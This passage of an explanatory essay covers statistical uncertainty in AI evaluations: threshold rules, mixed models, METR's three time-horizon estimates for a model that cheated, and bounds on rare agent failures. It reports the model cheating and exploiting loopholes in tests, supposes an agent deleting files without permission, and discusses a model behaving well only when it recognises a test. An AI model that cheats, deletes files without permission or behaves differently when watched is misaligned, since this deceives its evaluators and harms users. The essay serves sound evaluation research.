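Luettgau and colleagues also criticise safety rules that depend on whether a score crosses a fixed line. Suppose a developer promises extra precautions if a model can solve 25% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model solves 120 out of 500, or 24%. The score is below the line, but if we assume beforehand that every success rate is equally likely, there is still about a one-in-three chance that the true rate is above 25%. A rule could instead require precautions whenever that chance exceeds, say, 10%.

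NIST applied a related method, generalized linear mixed models, to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. The method requires more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the results. It also estimates how difficult each question is for the models. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned.

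NIST's analysis separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Qiu's separates variation between templates or projects from variation between individual problems and repeated attempts. Neither includes a component for agent software or prompt wording, so evaluators who want a margin like the 4.7 in the table will generally have to collect the data themselves. The review by Bean and colleagues showed that most do far less. According to NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

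### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task at which the OpenAI model succeeds on half its attempts. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same kind of agent software. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Research & Development World reports the estimates under this rule and two alternatives.

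| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The interval in the second row is very wide but doesn't include the 11.3 hours in the first. It shows how far the estimate might move with other tasks and runs, but only if METR leaves out the cheating. More tasks could narrow the interval under each rule for handling cheating, but they wouldn't show which rule to use.

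The three scoring rules suit different questions. Counting cheating as failure suits a customer who needs work done without cheating, but it may underestimate what Sol can do, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success assumes that a loophole is as good as a solution, and the result is far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks. Leaving those runs out discards data on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a long horizon. METR does not regard any of the three results as a robust measurement. Publishing all three was more informative than choosing one and giving it a margin of error.

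### No failures in 300 runs

Suppose a company tests an agent 300 times and it never deletes a file without permission. The observed failure rate is zero, and the ordinary formula gives a margin of error of zero. But if the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 independent runs without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So with 95% confidence, the test can rule out only failure rates above about 1%. The Bayesian formula that Bowyer and colleagues recommend gives almost the same limit.

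The limit after *n* runs without a failure is about 3/*n*. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day could therefore pass the company's test and still delete files in 100 of those tasks. To support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 runs, the company would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

The limit applies only to the mixture of contexts in the test. If only 15 of the 300 runs involved a nearly full disk, where an agent has more reason to delete things, the limit for that context is 18%. The model may also recognise the test. If it does so in nine runs out of ten and always behaves well in those runs, only about 30 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise the test, and the limit for that case is nearly 10%.

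Monitoring after release can add evidence, but Pan and colleagues point out that records of failures rarely show how much a system was used. Without that figure, three reported deletions might be three in 100 tasks or three in a million.

### What no interval covers

A variance component describes variation across contexts like those in the test. Ten polite, typed English wordings may give a margin of 4.7 points, but that margin doesn't show how the system will perform when an angry customer speaks Welsh over the phone. An evaluator has to test that context or argue that it resembles the tested ones in whatever affects performance, because no calculation from the existing results can replace either step.

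An interval can also be narrow but estimate the wrong quantity. Jo and Wilson argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability relies on a theory of what capability is, usually without stating it. A plain average treats every item as equally informative. Item response theory, the method behind the Epoch index, instead infers ability by giving more credit for success on hard items. In other theories, capability is a set of skills, some of which may depend on others.

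Jo and Wilson interpreted the same results from seven small open-weight models under four such theories. The plain average and item response theory gave mostly similar rankings, but the two skill-based theories gave different scores for social reasoning. The models had done badly at recommending films, and the simpler theory could account for this only through lower social reasoning scores. The other theory included a skill for knowledge of the world, so many of the mistakes could be explained by the models not knowing the films, and their social reasoning scores were markedly higher.

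The experiment shows that an interval around a "social reasoning" score depends on a map of skills that may be wrong. It doesn't show which account is right, because the researchers chose both maps. They could test the maps by giving the models social questions that require no knowledge of films.

Jo and Wilson discuss the objection that benchmarks are engineering tools that help developers choose quickly between versions and need no theory. They accept this use but reply that people often repeat the scores later as claims about general progress. The objection seems right for a developer who is only choosing between two versions for a known task, because a record of the results and a fair prediction are enough for that choice. But describing a system as "good at social reasoning" requires a theory.

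Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card to make such choices visible. On it, evaluators state what a higher score should mean, what structure the tasks have, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under another plausible theory. Part of the card for the model in the worked example might read: "70% is the average success rate on 500 school mathematics problems, with a 95% margin of error of 4.7 points for the choice of problems and of ten typed English wordings. We used one model version and one provider, without tools. We did not test long conversations or other languages, and we do not interpret the score as general reasoning ability."
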